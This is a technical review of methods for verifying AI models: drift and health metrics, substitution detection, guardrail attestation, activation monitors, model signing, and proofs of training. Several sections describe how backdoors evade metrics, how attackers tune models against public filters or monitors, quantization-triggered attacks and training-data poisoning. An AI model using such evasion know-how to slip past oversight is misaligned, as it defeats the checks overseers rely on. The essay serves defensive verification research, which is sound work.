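The change may come from the applicants rather than the model. Suppose half of the applicants during validation had salaried jobs and half were self-employed. The model approved 70% of the salaried applicants, referred 20% and rejected 10%. For the self-employed, the figures were 30%, 30% and 40%. The baseline is the average of the two groups, which is 50% approved, 25% referred and 25% rejected. If self-employed people stop applying, the shares move to 70%, 20% and 10%, even though the model's weights have not changed.

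Measuring the inputs too would help explain such a change. If a bank's outputs drifted while its inputs stayed the same, the bank would have more reason to suspect the model. In the original framework, Fields defines drift on the inputs, so the move from a half-and-half mix to salaried applicants only would count as 1 bit of drift. But MAI-1 defines drift on the outputs and does not require measuring the inputs.

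A dangerous change can also have almost no effect on the numbers. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes the model approve any application that contains a certain phrase, and one application in a million contains it. The resulting divergence is at most about four trillionths of a bit. Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 ordinary decisions would typically produce a divergence of about 0.00014 bits, which is tens of millions of times larger. Neither number would change if the model approved the usual share of applicants but chose the wrong people.

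### Problems with the measures

The gradient measure applies only during training, when software uses the gradient to work out how to adjust each weight. Fields's framework compares the size of each gradient with its recent average and treats a ratio above about 10 as an anomaly. For example, if the average is 2 and the next gradient is 25, the ratio is 12.5, which counts as an anomaly. This could be a useful check on a training run.

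MAI-1 instead uses the largest Lyapunov exponent of the model's "parameter dynamics", the rate at which a small difference in the weights grows. The exponent is about 0.69 if the difference doubles at every step and about −0.69 if it halves. The weights do not normally change while a model answers prompts, so any difference stays the same and the exponent is zero, whatever the model writes. MAI-1 requires this field even for a model that has finished learning.

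The term "output distribution" is also unclear for a chatbot. It could mean the probabilities of the next token, the topics of the answers or the share of refusals. Fields deliberately lets each provider decide how to calculate the entropy, so two providers could report different values for the same model. A provider could also raise the entropy by making the model choose its words more randomly, without making it more responsive to prompts.

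Dirichlet energy has a similar problem. If every representation in the earlier example doubled, the energy would rise from 5 to 20, although the model would still treat the same inputs as similar. The framework's range of 0.8 to 1.2 applies to the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links, not to the energy. MAI-1 leaves the range to be set during each model's validation.

MAI-1 derives its temperature ceiling partly from the DDR5 standard for main memory, although the measure concerns SRAM, the fast memory inside the GPU chip.

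Each signed record includes both the measured values and their limits, so anyone can check that a measured 1.16 is below the limit of 1.2. Fields argues that this stops providers from grading themselves, but someone still has to choose the limit, and the method for choosing it is in a private version of the specification. A valid signature is evidence that a particular program on a particular machine computed a number, but not that the number is related to safety. Fields reports no experiment that tests whether breaching a limit predicts unsafe behavior.

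### The limits Fields accepts

Fields concedes that the five measures reduce a complex system to a few numbers, and that two models with the same entropy can have different biases. A model could discriminate against a protected group and still score as healthy on every measure. An attacker who knows the measures can also train a model to satisfy them. Fields cites two backdoors that evaded existing defenses as examples of what attackers can hide. One reduces ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. The other replaces a single small component of the network and works more than 99.55% of the time.

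Fields responds that an attacker would struggle to satisfy all five measures at once, and that periodic audits using other methods could catch what the measures miss. The audits are the more convincing safeguard. The loan backdoor leaves entropy and drift unchanged without any effort by the attacker, so adding more averages of the same kind would not expose it.

Small differences in GPU arithmetic can cause two untampered training runs with identical inputs to produce different measurements, so a verifier has to accept a range of values. A wider range causes fewer false alarms but also makes tampering easier to hide.

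### Does Rice's theorem apply to a finite network?

Fields calls Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computation, the "ultimate ceiling" on attestation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property. Fields concludes that no attestation system can guarantee safe behavior for all future inputs.

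But Rice's theorem is about programs that can use unlimited memory and may run forever. A fixed neural network that reads and writes a limited number of tokens has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs. In principle, someone could try every input and look for a forbidden answer, so the question is decidable. In practice there are far too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of only 100 tokens.

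The theorem becomes more relevant when a model can write programs, run them and store unlimited data, because the system then resembles a general-purpose computer. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Researchers can still prove properties of particular programs, as Kang did for two small AI services. To prove anything about safety, they first need a precise definition of "safe".

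Fields's practical conclusion does not depend on the theorem, because a model can produce a harmful answer while all five numbers stay within their limits.

### Committing to internal features before the check

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (April 2026), Liu tested the closest thing to signed internal measurements. The test was meant to identify which model had answered, not whether it was healthy.

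Liu used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognizable patterns, such as a point of grammar.

An earlier method, SVIP, asks the provider for a value based on the model's internal state after the customer has received the answer. A dishonest provider can serve customers from a cheap model and run the advertised one only when a verifier asks. Liu's protocol makes the provider commit first:

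1. The provider extracts the features at a published layer of the model for each token and keeps the 32 strongest, with their values.
2. It hashes each token's list together with the model's name, a nonce, and hashes of the prompt and answer. It combines these hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the root along with the answer.
3. The verifier picks tokens at random, and the provider reveals their lists and the sibling hashes.
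4. The verifier checks the lists against the root and compares them with a public library of 96 probes. Each probe is a test prompt with the features that the genuine model produces on it.

To compute the score, the verifier divides the difference between each feature's revealed and expected values by that feature's normal variation, then averages the results. If the expected value is 4.0, the normal variation is 0.5 and the revealed value is 4.4, the feature contributes 0.8. A missing feature's value counts as zero, so if this feature were missing, it would contribute 8. The verifier rejects the session if the score exceeds a threshold.

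Liu tested the method on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and it rejected every substitute. On Qwen3-1.7B, it rejected scores above 1.509, and four unmodified substitutes from the same and other families scored between 52 and 81. The most successful attacker, who had access to the whole library, trained an adapter for a smaller Qwen model and lowered the score to 4.19. All 11 substitutes in one comparison passed an SVIP-style check but failed Liu's. The commitment added 18.5% to processing time for single requests but only 2.1% for batches of 32.

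The false-alarm rate is less certain. None of 112 honest runs on Qwen3-1.7B exceeded the threshold, but Liu had set it at the highest score among those runs. An earlier threshold of 1.13, based on 64 runs, would have rejected 24 of the next 48 honest runs, which used different random seeds and another GPU. A provider that changed its hardware could therefore fail the check without changing its model.

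To show that nobody could invent a convincing list, Liu calculates that no list of 32 features can score below 44.24 against all 96 probes. But an honest provider's list also has 32 features, and the honest runs scored no higher than 1.509. Liu probably compared each honest run only with the probe whose prompt it had used. If so, the calculation does not rule out forgery by a provider that recognizes a prompt from the public library and copies its published values.

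Liu acknowledges that the commitment does not prove that the features came from the text the customer received. A provider could run the advertised model to create the commitment but send the customer a cheaper model's answer. In a test on one GPU, this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would save little time by cheating.

The threat model covers only sessions with a commitment and excludes attackers who retrain an entire model to match the library. Liu did not test models of 70 billion parameters or more. Creating the library also requires running the genuine model. If the weights are secret, only the provider or an auditor with access can do this, so an outsider would have to trust one of them.

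### Proving that a safety filter ran

A provider can avoid defining "health" by attesting only that a particular safety filter checked an answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system for AI agents, programs in which a model plans and uses tools.

The developer puts an open-source filter inside a wrapper program, which runs in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's system measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and answer. A user can calculate the expected measurement from the public code without seeing the agent.

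Jin and colleagues tried to cheat by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the answer in another 100. All the altered versions failed verification. Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary server that could run the agent cost $0.0104. The TEE server was more expensive mainly because everything in this kind of TEE has to fit in memory.

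The filters were much less reliable than the evidence that they had run. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The unsafe messages it missed would still get through with a valid proof. Loki, a program that checks facts through web searches, caught 81% of the false claims.

Because the filter's code is public, a malicious developer can also test the agent against it until harmful answers get through. And if the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text instructions that cannot be executed. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

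In the test setup, the filter (Llama Guard 3) and the agent's underlying model (GPT-5.1) each ran on an outside service. The attestation therefore covers the code that sent the requests, but not the models that answered them. If the service substituted a weaker filter, the check would still pass. Running the filter inside attested hardware and hashing its weights would close this gap.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

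Filters that read text increasingly miss what happens inside a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) warned that problems may become harder to catch from a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of its thinking happens internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

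An alternative is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works. Lindsey says that the growing share of unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Without a full account of how internal activity produces behavior, developers have to test a monitor to learn what its alarms mean.

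A provider could attest an activation monitor much as it would a text filter. Software in the TEE would hash the model, the monitor and the alarm threshold, then sign the monitor's result together with the answer. It would also have to ensure that the activations came from the model that wrote the answer. Otherwise, a provider could run the monitor on a harmless model and send the customer another model's output.

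Publishing the monitor would let outsiders examine it but would also help attackers train a model to evade it. An auditor could instead test a secret monitor and sign its hash and error rates, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed for tests of whole models. A customer would then know that a monitor with measured error rates had checked the answer and had not flagged it.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 answers in a million are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones. Automatically suspending the model after each alarm, as MAI-1 allows for a red status, would be a mistake more than 99% of the time. Such a monitor would be more useful for choosing which answers a person should review.

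## Signatures, bills of materials and logs for the model supply chain

A server can attest the correct hash of its weights even if someone poisoned them before they arrived. Many companies run models they did not train. One organization may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third compressed it. Supply-chain records are signed statements about these earlier steps.

### From the publisher to the deployer

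Suppose a bank downloads an open model to run on its own servers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for checking such downloads called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the publisher signs one list that covers every file in the release. The publisher can use its own keys or Sigstore, a public service for signing software. With Sigstore, the process works as follows:

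1. The publisher's signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. It writes a manifest with each file's name and hash.
2. The publisher logs in with an ordinary Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that links a new signing key to that account, so the publisher has no long-term key to protect.
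3. The tool signs the manifest and sends a record of the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds the record to a Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof, the sibling hashes that connect the record to the tree's root.
4. The publisher puts the manifest, signature, certificate and inclusion proof in one small file and distributes it with the model.
5. The bank's tool checks the signature, the inclusion proof and whether the certificate names the publisher the bank expects.
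6. The tool hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If they differ, the bank does not load the model.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates verification by signing a small IBM model and then deleting its settings file, which makes the check fail. A single signature over all the model's files also stops an attacker from combining the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another. If the publisher had signed each file separately, every signature in that mixture would still be valid.

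Anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the bank has to know which identity to expect. IBM, for example, tells users to check that Granite.Preview@ibm.com signed its Granite models.

If a thief takes over that account and signs a poisoned model, the model will pass the bank's check. But the signature will also appear in the public log, where the publisher can notice it. The signing tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises publishers to watch the log for signatures under their own names.

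A signature protects only the files it covers. Many models come with a template, text that the software wraps around each user's prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through such templates when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before use would prevent the attack.

If version 1 of a model has a known flaw, an attacker who controls the download site can offer version 1, with its original signature intact, in place of version 2. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore proposes checking the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer.

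### Many publishers sign, but few servers check

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog. IBM signs its Granite models, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically when their developers upload them. Automatic signing would take developers almost no effort, but a signature made at upload cannot reveal that an intruder altered the files beforehand.

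Signature checking has advanced more slowly. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand on the servers that download models. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares checksums, which catches damaged files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* treats the signature check as a separate step for the customer.

Hashing adds too little time to justify skipping it if it is done during the download. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading 140 gigabytes took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the server had to read everything from disk again.

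Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers. In the proposed strict mode, a server would not start if the signature were missing, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July.

### What went into the model

The bank can't learn anything about the training data from a valid signature on the finished files. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But nobody could automatically find all the models derived from the dataset, because no software connected them to it (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

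An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. For a fine-tuned model, it might give the names and hashes of the original model and the training data, the data's license, and the versions of the software libraries. If a dataset later turns out to be contaminated, a company can search its bills for the dataset's hash.

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of ordinary software and later added fields for AI. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) use CycloneDX to record whether a model's files contain code, what security scans found, and which permissions the model needs. They propose, but have not yet tested, a gate that reads such records before a model enters a company's systems and then admits, quarantines or blocks it.

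These lists can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running an AI system. The projects depended directly or indirectly on 11,508 software packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. The dependencies contained nearly four times as many lines as the 48 projects themselves.

### How the model was made

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, while in-toto, a framework for securing software production, records the steps that produced it. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. The project's owner signs a plan that specifies the steps, their order and who may perform them. If the data-cleaning step produced a file with the hash 5b1e… but the training step used a file with the hash 90cc…, a verifier knows that someone changed the data between the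 two steps.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a standard statement about how a build service produced a file and grades how hard that statement is to forge. At the first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to sign it. At the third, the service also has to prevent the people who run builds from accessing the signing key.

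Both frameworks' formats can list any number of inputs, including several parent models. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that SLSA already has general-purpose fields for inputs and build settings. AI developers mainly lack an agreement on what to put in those fields. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither framework can represent AI models properly, because a model can have several parents and its training involves chance, but this is too strong as a criticism of the formats.

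A supplier could still give a customer one signed statement and a regulator a different one. The IETF designed SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) to make this detectable. The supplier sends its signed statement to a transparency service, which applies its admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The customer accepts only statements with receipts. An auditor with access to the log can look for contradictions among the supplier's registered statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published in June as RFC 9943.

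| Standard | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | The files in a release and who signed them | Version 1.0 appeared in 2025, and the October 2025 signing tool is still labeled alpha |
| CycloneDX | The components of a product, including models and datasets | Published as the international standard ECMA-424 |
| SPDX | The components of a product, including models and datasets | Version 3.0 added fields for AI |
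| in-toto | Who carried out each step, with what inputs and outputs | An established project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation |
| SLSA | How a build service produced a file | Version 1.2 |
| SCITT | Signed statements of any kind, in a log | On the IETF's standards track since June 2026 |

Bills of materials are not yet widely used. *AIBoMGen* attributes this partly to immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping the lists up to date.

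### What a verifier can learn without the data

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking the whole chain, from the training data to each answer. It is an individual's draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Its sample record illustrates how little an outsider may be able to check.

The record describes a training set of 15 million documents. It contains the root of a Merkle tree over them and statements that all of them are licensed and that a screening for poisoned documents found none. The provider signs and dates the record. A verifier who cannot see the documents can confirm that the provider made these statements and has not changed them since. The date is the provider's own claim, but an entry in an independent log would show that the record existed by the time it was logged.

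The provider can later prove that a document was in the set by revealing it with at most 24 sibling hashes. This could help an author who wants to know whether the provider used a book. The proof requires the provider's cooperation, and an ordinary tree of this kind does not allow an equally short proof that a book was absent.

The licenses and the screening remain unverified. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, regardless of model or dataset size. That would be one document in 60,000 here, and the root would be equally valid with or without them. A separate proof about training is needed to show that the provider trained the model on this set.

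| Record | What the verifier can establish | What the verifier cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Someone with this identity signed exactly these files | Whether the model is safe |
| Log entry with an inclusion proof | The signature is on public record and existed by a certain time | Whether the publisher intended it |
| Bill of materials | The signer claims that these ingredients went into the model | Whether the list is complete and correct |
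| in-toto or SLSA statement | The signer claims that a step turned these inputs into these outputs | Whether the step really happened that way |
| SCITT receipt | A transparency service accepted the statement | Whether the statement is true |

A signed claim can be useful even if it is false, because its hashes commit the provider to a specific dataset. A court or regulator that later gains access can check the documents against the record, so the provider cannot substitute a cleaner set undetected.

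### Two systems that observe the training

A record's claims are more convincing if the party that benefits from them does not write the record. Atlas and AIBoMGen both generate records automatically during training, but they rely on different parties.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) addresses the case in which a company pays a cloud provider to train a model but doesn't fully trust the provider. A monitoring program runs alongside each stage of the work and hashes the data and models that go in and come out. The training code runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, and the monitoring program signs its record with a key generated there.

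Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can start with the finished model and follow the hashes back to the original data. The records use C2PA, a format developed to trace the origin and editing of photos and videos, and a modified version of Rekor stores them.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary, and both models are far smaller than current chatbots.

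Atlas assumes that the verifier and the log's operator are honest. But in the prototype, the verifier is part of the monitoring program on the training provider's system, so an outside customer would need a separate verifier. Atlas did not yet include GPU attestation, and its threat model excludes physical attacks such as the one that later extracted Intel keys.

AIBoMGen, from Ghent University, needs no special hardware but requires everyone to trust the training platform. An engineer uploads a model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface but cannot run code on the training machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and hashes all inputs and outputs. It then signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials, which anyone with the platform's public key can check.

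Generating the records took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The bigger drawback is that the platform supports only certain tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and does not let engineers use their own training scripts. Developers of large language models change their training code constantly, so they could not use the platform.

The platform's operator also holds the only signing key, so a dishonest operator, or anyone who stole the key, could sign anything. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Even an honest operator would sign a correct record for a model trained on poisoned data, because the platform checks that a dataset's format is valid but not whether its contents are harmful.

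### Why rebuilding a model does not expose tampering

To guard against a compromised build system, outsiders can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare the result with the published file, as they can with the private AI services described earlier. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, passed this test.

Cesarano and Monperrus explain why the same test fails for trained models. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs do many additions at once and do not always finish them in the same order. Over millions of training steps, the differences grow, and two runs produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either.

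Developers can force a fixed order on identical machines, though this usually slows the run. An outsider would still need the training data and a similar number of GPUs to repeat it.

Suppose an attacker takes over a company's training cluster and adds a backdoor to the model. The company's systems hash, sign and log the result as usual, so all of these records are valid. Even if a customer managed to retrain the model on clean machines, a different hash wouldn't be evidence of the backdoor, because the hash would differ without one too.

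In early 2026, attackers compromised the build system of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI services, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the attack as a case in which a legitimate build system put valid signatures on malicious code.

Google (2025) acknowledges the problem in its announcement of model signing, where it says users can trust a signed model if the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised". That condition is not enough, because a secure cluster can train on poisoned data.

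### Checking the steps that can be repeated

Cesarano and Monperrus propose three remedies. Developers could attest the training run with protected hardware, as Atlas does. They could also work out how much honest runs normally differ and test whether a repeated run falls within that range. Neither method is available yet at the scale of the largest models. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the third remedy, dividing the work into steps, the most practical. Outsiders would repeat the predictable steps, such as data preparation and quantization, and compare hashes, so only the training itself would need to be attested.

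Liu and Tsai tested this idea on quantization. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on personal computers. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization exactly. In particular, none fully described the software environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They succeeded with one using only the published information. After they added the compiler's rounding setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on a standard x86 processor. Publishers could therefore make most such files checkable by also recording these details.

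Liu and Tsai could not exactly reconstruct one input, the calibration data that quantization software often uses to identify the most important weights. When they recalculated this data for one model from the same text, every set of values differed slightly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration data and sign its hash.

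The company or volunteer who quantizes a model would sign a list of all the inputs used. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and post their results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would not have to repeat it.

Comparing a file exactly with the rebuilt one would catch small changes that a looser comparison could miss. Sharif's draft accepts small differences, within error limits set for each layer. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" using changes too small for their statistical tests to detect.

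But an exact comparison cannot expose malicious inputs. An attacker could choose harmful calibration data, and its signed hash would show only which data was used. Attackers can also prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it, and Sharif cites research in which this attack worked 88.7% of the time. In both cases, an honest rebuilder would reproduce the harmful file exactly and report a match.

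## Evidence about how a model was trained

A provider may claim that a particular dataset and training procedure produced its weights. A verifier cannot confirm this from the weights alone, and the provider may refuse to share the weights or the data.

A provider could falsely claim that it gave a model safety training, or conceal that it trained the model on pirated books or on the questions of a public test, which would inflate the model's score on that test. The amount of computation used in training matters too, because the EU AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ calculations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that regulators depend on companies' own reports to enforce such thresholds.

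Training in a TEE can produce evidence about the data. PAL\*M does this, but it does not yet cover training across several machines. Other methods repeat part of the training, prove it mathematically or test only the finished model.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to change the weights so that the model makes smaller errors on them. Anyone with the old weights and the batch can repeat the step and compare the result.

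Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a protocol on this idea, partly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. It works as follows:

1. The provider starts from random weights. If it starts from an existing model instead, it has to supply a proof for that model too.
2. At every step, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of them, and the training settings.
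3. At regular intervals, such as every 100 steps, it saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights.
4. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
5. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random and measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints.
6. For the largest moves, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the hashes of the batches and repeats the steps. It accepts the segment if its own result matches the provider's next checkpoint within a tolerance, which allows for differences in GPU rounding.

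The records are large. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 100 checkpoints would take up 14 terabytes. The verifier also needs the data for every step it repeats. If it repeats 5% of the steps in each of ten passes through the dataset, it will see about 40% of the examples.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. A year later, the same group and one new colleague showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that it could take far less. Nobody knows exactly how much rounding should change a training run, so false steps can fall within the verifier's tolerance. The verifier also repeats only the largest updates, and a forger who knows this can influence which steps it checks.

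Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove a proof-of-learning scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works. Proof-of-learning is now mainly of historical interest, although later methods still save checkpoints and repeat training steps as it did.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that removes the need for a tolerance by controlling differences in rounding, so that a trusted auditor can reproduce the training. In one small test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5 seconds. An auditor could not afford to repeat the training of the largest models, where a single run can cost tens of millions of dollars.

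### Testing whether a model saw its declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses which data a provider used to train a model. The provider gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

The provider must derive its random choices from the training data, which makes a false transcript harder to construct. It hashes every training example, then hashes all the results together with a number it chooses. The final hash is the seed from which the software generates the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. The provider cannot design examples that steer training toward a model it already has, because it does not know when the software will use them.

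The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data that supposedly came just before it. Choi and colleagues found that language models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. They measure this with the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve:

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

Suppose the loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on a passage from the seventh segment of the training data. The difference, 0.2, is the memorization. If the transcript is true, memorization of that passage should usually jump at the seventh checkpoint and then fade. A checkpoint the provider made up would not show the jump.

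Testing 1% of the data in this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier decides to repeat. The researchers tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined public models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The tests exposed a transcript that joined two separate training runs, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. They also exposed checkpoints that the researchers made by averaging the weights of two others. When the researchers left out part of a segment, the missing passages produced no jump, so the verifier could identify which segment to repeat.

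Extra data is harder to find because the verifier cannot test a model's memory of a document the verifier does not know about. Adding 50% more web text to one training segment, or 5% of computer code, made the weights move unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the problem. A smaller addition might cause no visible jump. If it affected only one of the 18 segments and the verifier repeated two at random, the verifier would miss it 89% of the time. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

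The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the provider can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively after a model's initial training, so the transcript would omit an important part of a current model's training.

The verifier needs the weights and data to run the memory test, and hardware similar to the provider's to repeat a segment of training. A provider that wants to keep the weights and data secret could hand over only hashes and load the real files onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Someone would have to build and guard that cluster.

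### Recording each step as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the work to the provider. During training, a program on the provider's machines writes a signed chain of records. Each record contains hashes of the batch used in one training step and short fingerprints of the weights before and after that step. The fingerprint after step 10 must match the one before step 11, which makes it difficult to insert an unrecorded step between them.

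The program also reruns a random sample of about 1% of the steps and checks the results. If this were the only safeguard, a provider that falsified 100 steps would escape detection 37% of the time. With 500 false steps, the chance of escaping detection would be below 1%.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests on two GPUs, training with the system took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The system reliably detected both added and missing data in amounts large enough for a typical poisoning attack, whereas Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect additions.

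Someone who has a test question can check whether its hash is in the record without seeing the rest of the data. The check would miss a paraphrase, which would have a different hash. Verifying the complete dataset still requires access to it.

The system's main weakness is that the provider controls the computer that writes the records. Liu and Sharma rely on an obfuscated program, one whose code is deliberately hard to understand, and assume that the provider can't alter or imitate it. The obfuscation may deter a research group from exaggerating its results. A regulator should be more cautious about a large company or a state, which could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

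### Proving every update

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove how a model was trained, the provider commits to the dataset and starting weights, then proves that each new set of weights follows from the previous one and the committed data. The proof covers every training step, whereas rerunning a sample of steps checks only some of them, so any undeclared data that changed the weights would make the proof fail.

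Garg, Goel and colleagues developed zero-knowledge proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model (*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, 2023). Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues extended them to neural networks with a system called Kaizen (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). Kaizen combines the proofs of all training steps into a single 1.36-megabyte proof, which a verifier can check in about a tenth of a second however long the training lasted. But producing the proof took 22 minutes per step for an image model with only 10 million parameters.

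*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached models with 13 billion parameters by proving only the training of an adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that each training step takes about two to four minutes to prove, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU nearly 29 days. The proof also would not show how the original model was trained.

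*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Xia et al., 2025) reports a faster time of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. Its method can merge the steps into one certificate.

These proofs are slow because they must account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia and colleagues found that proving one adapter step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The software fits this onto an 80-gigabyte GPU by processing one layer at a time. The proofs also describe a slightly different calculation from ordinary training, because they use whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs normally train models with rounded fractions.

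Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a provider can bias a model through its choice of random seed and still run the training correctly, so even a perfect proof of every step does not rule out this bias. They instead prove that the finished model is close to the mathematical optimum. This works only for convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, so it does not work for language models.

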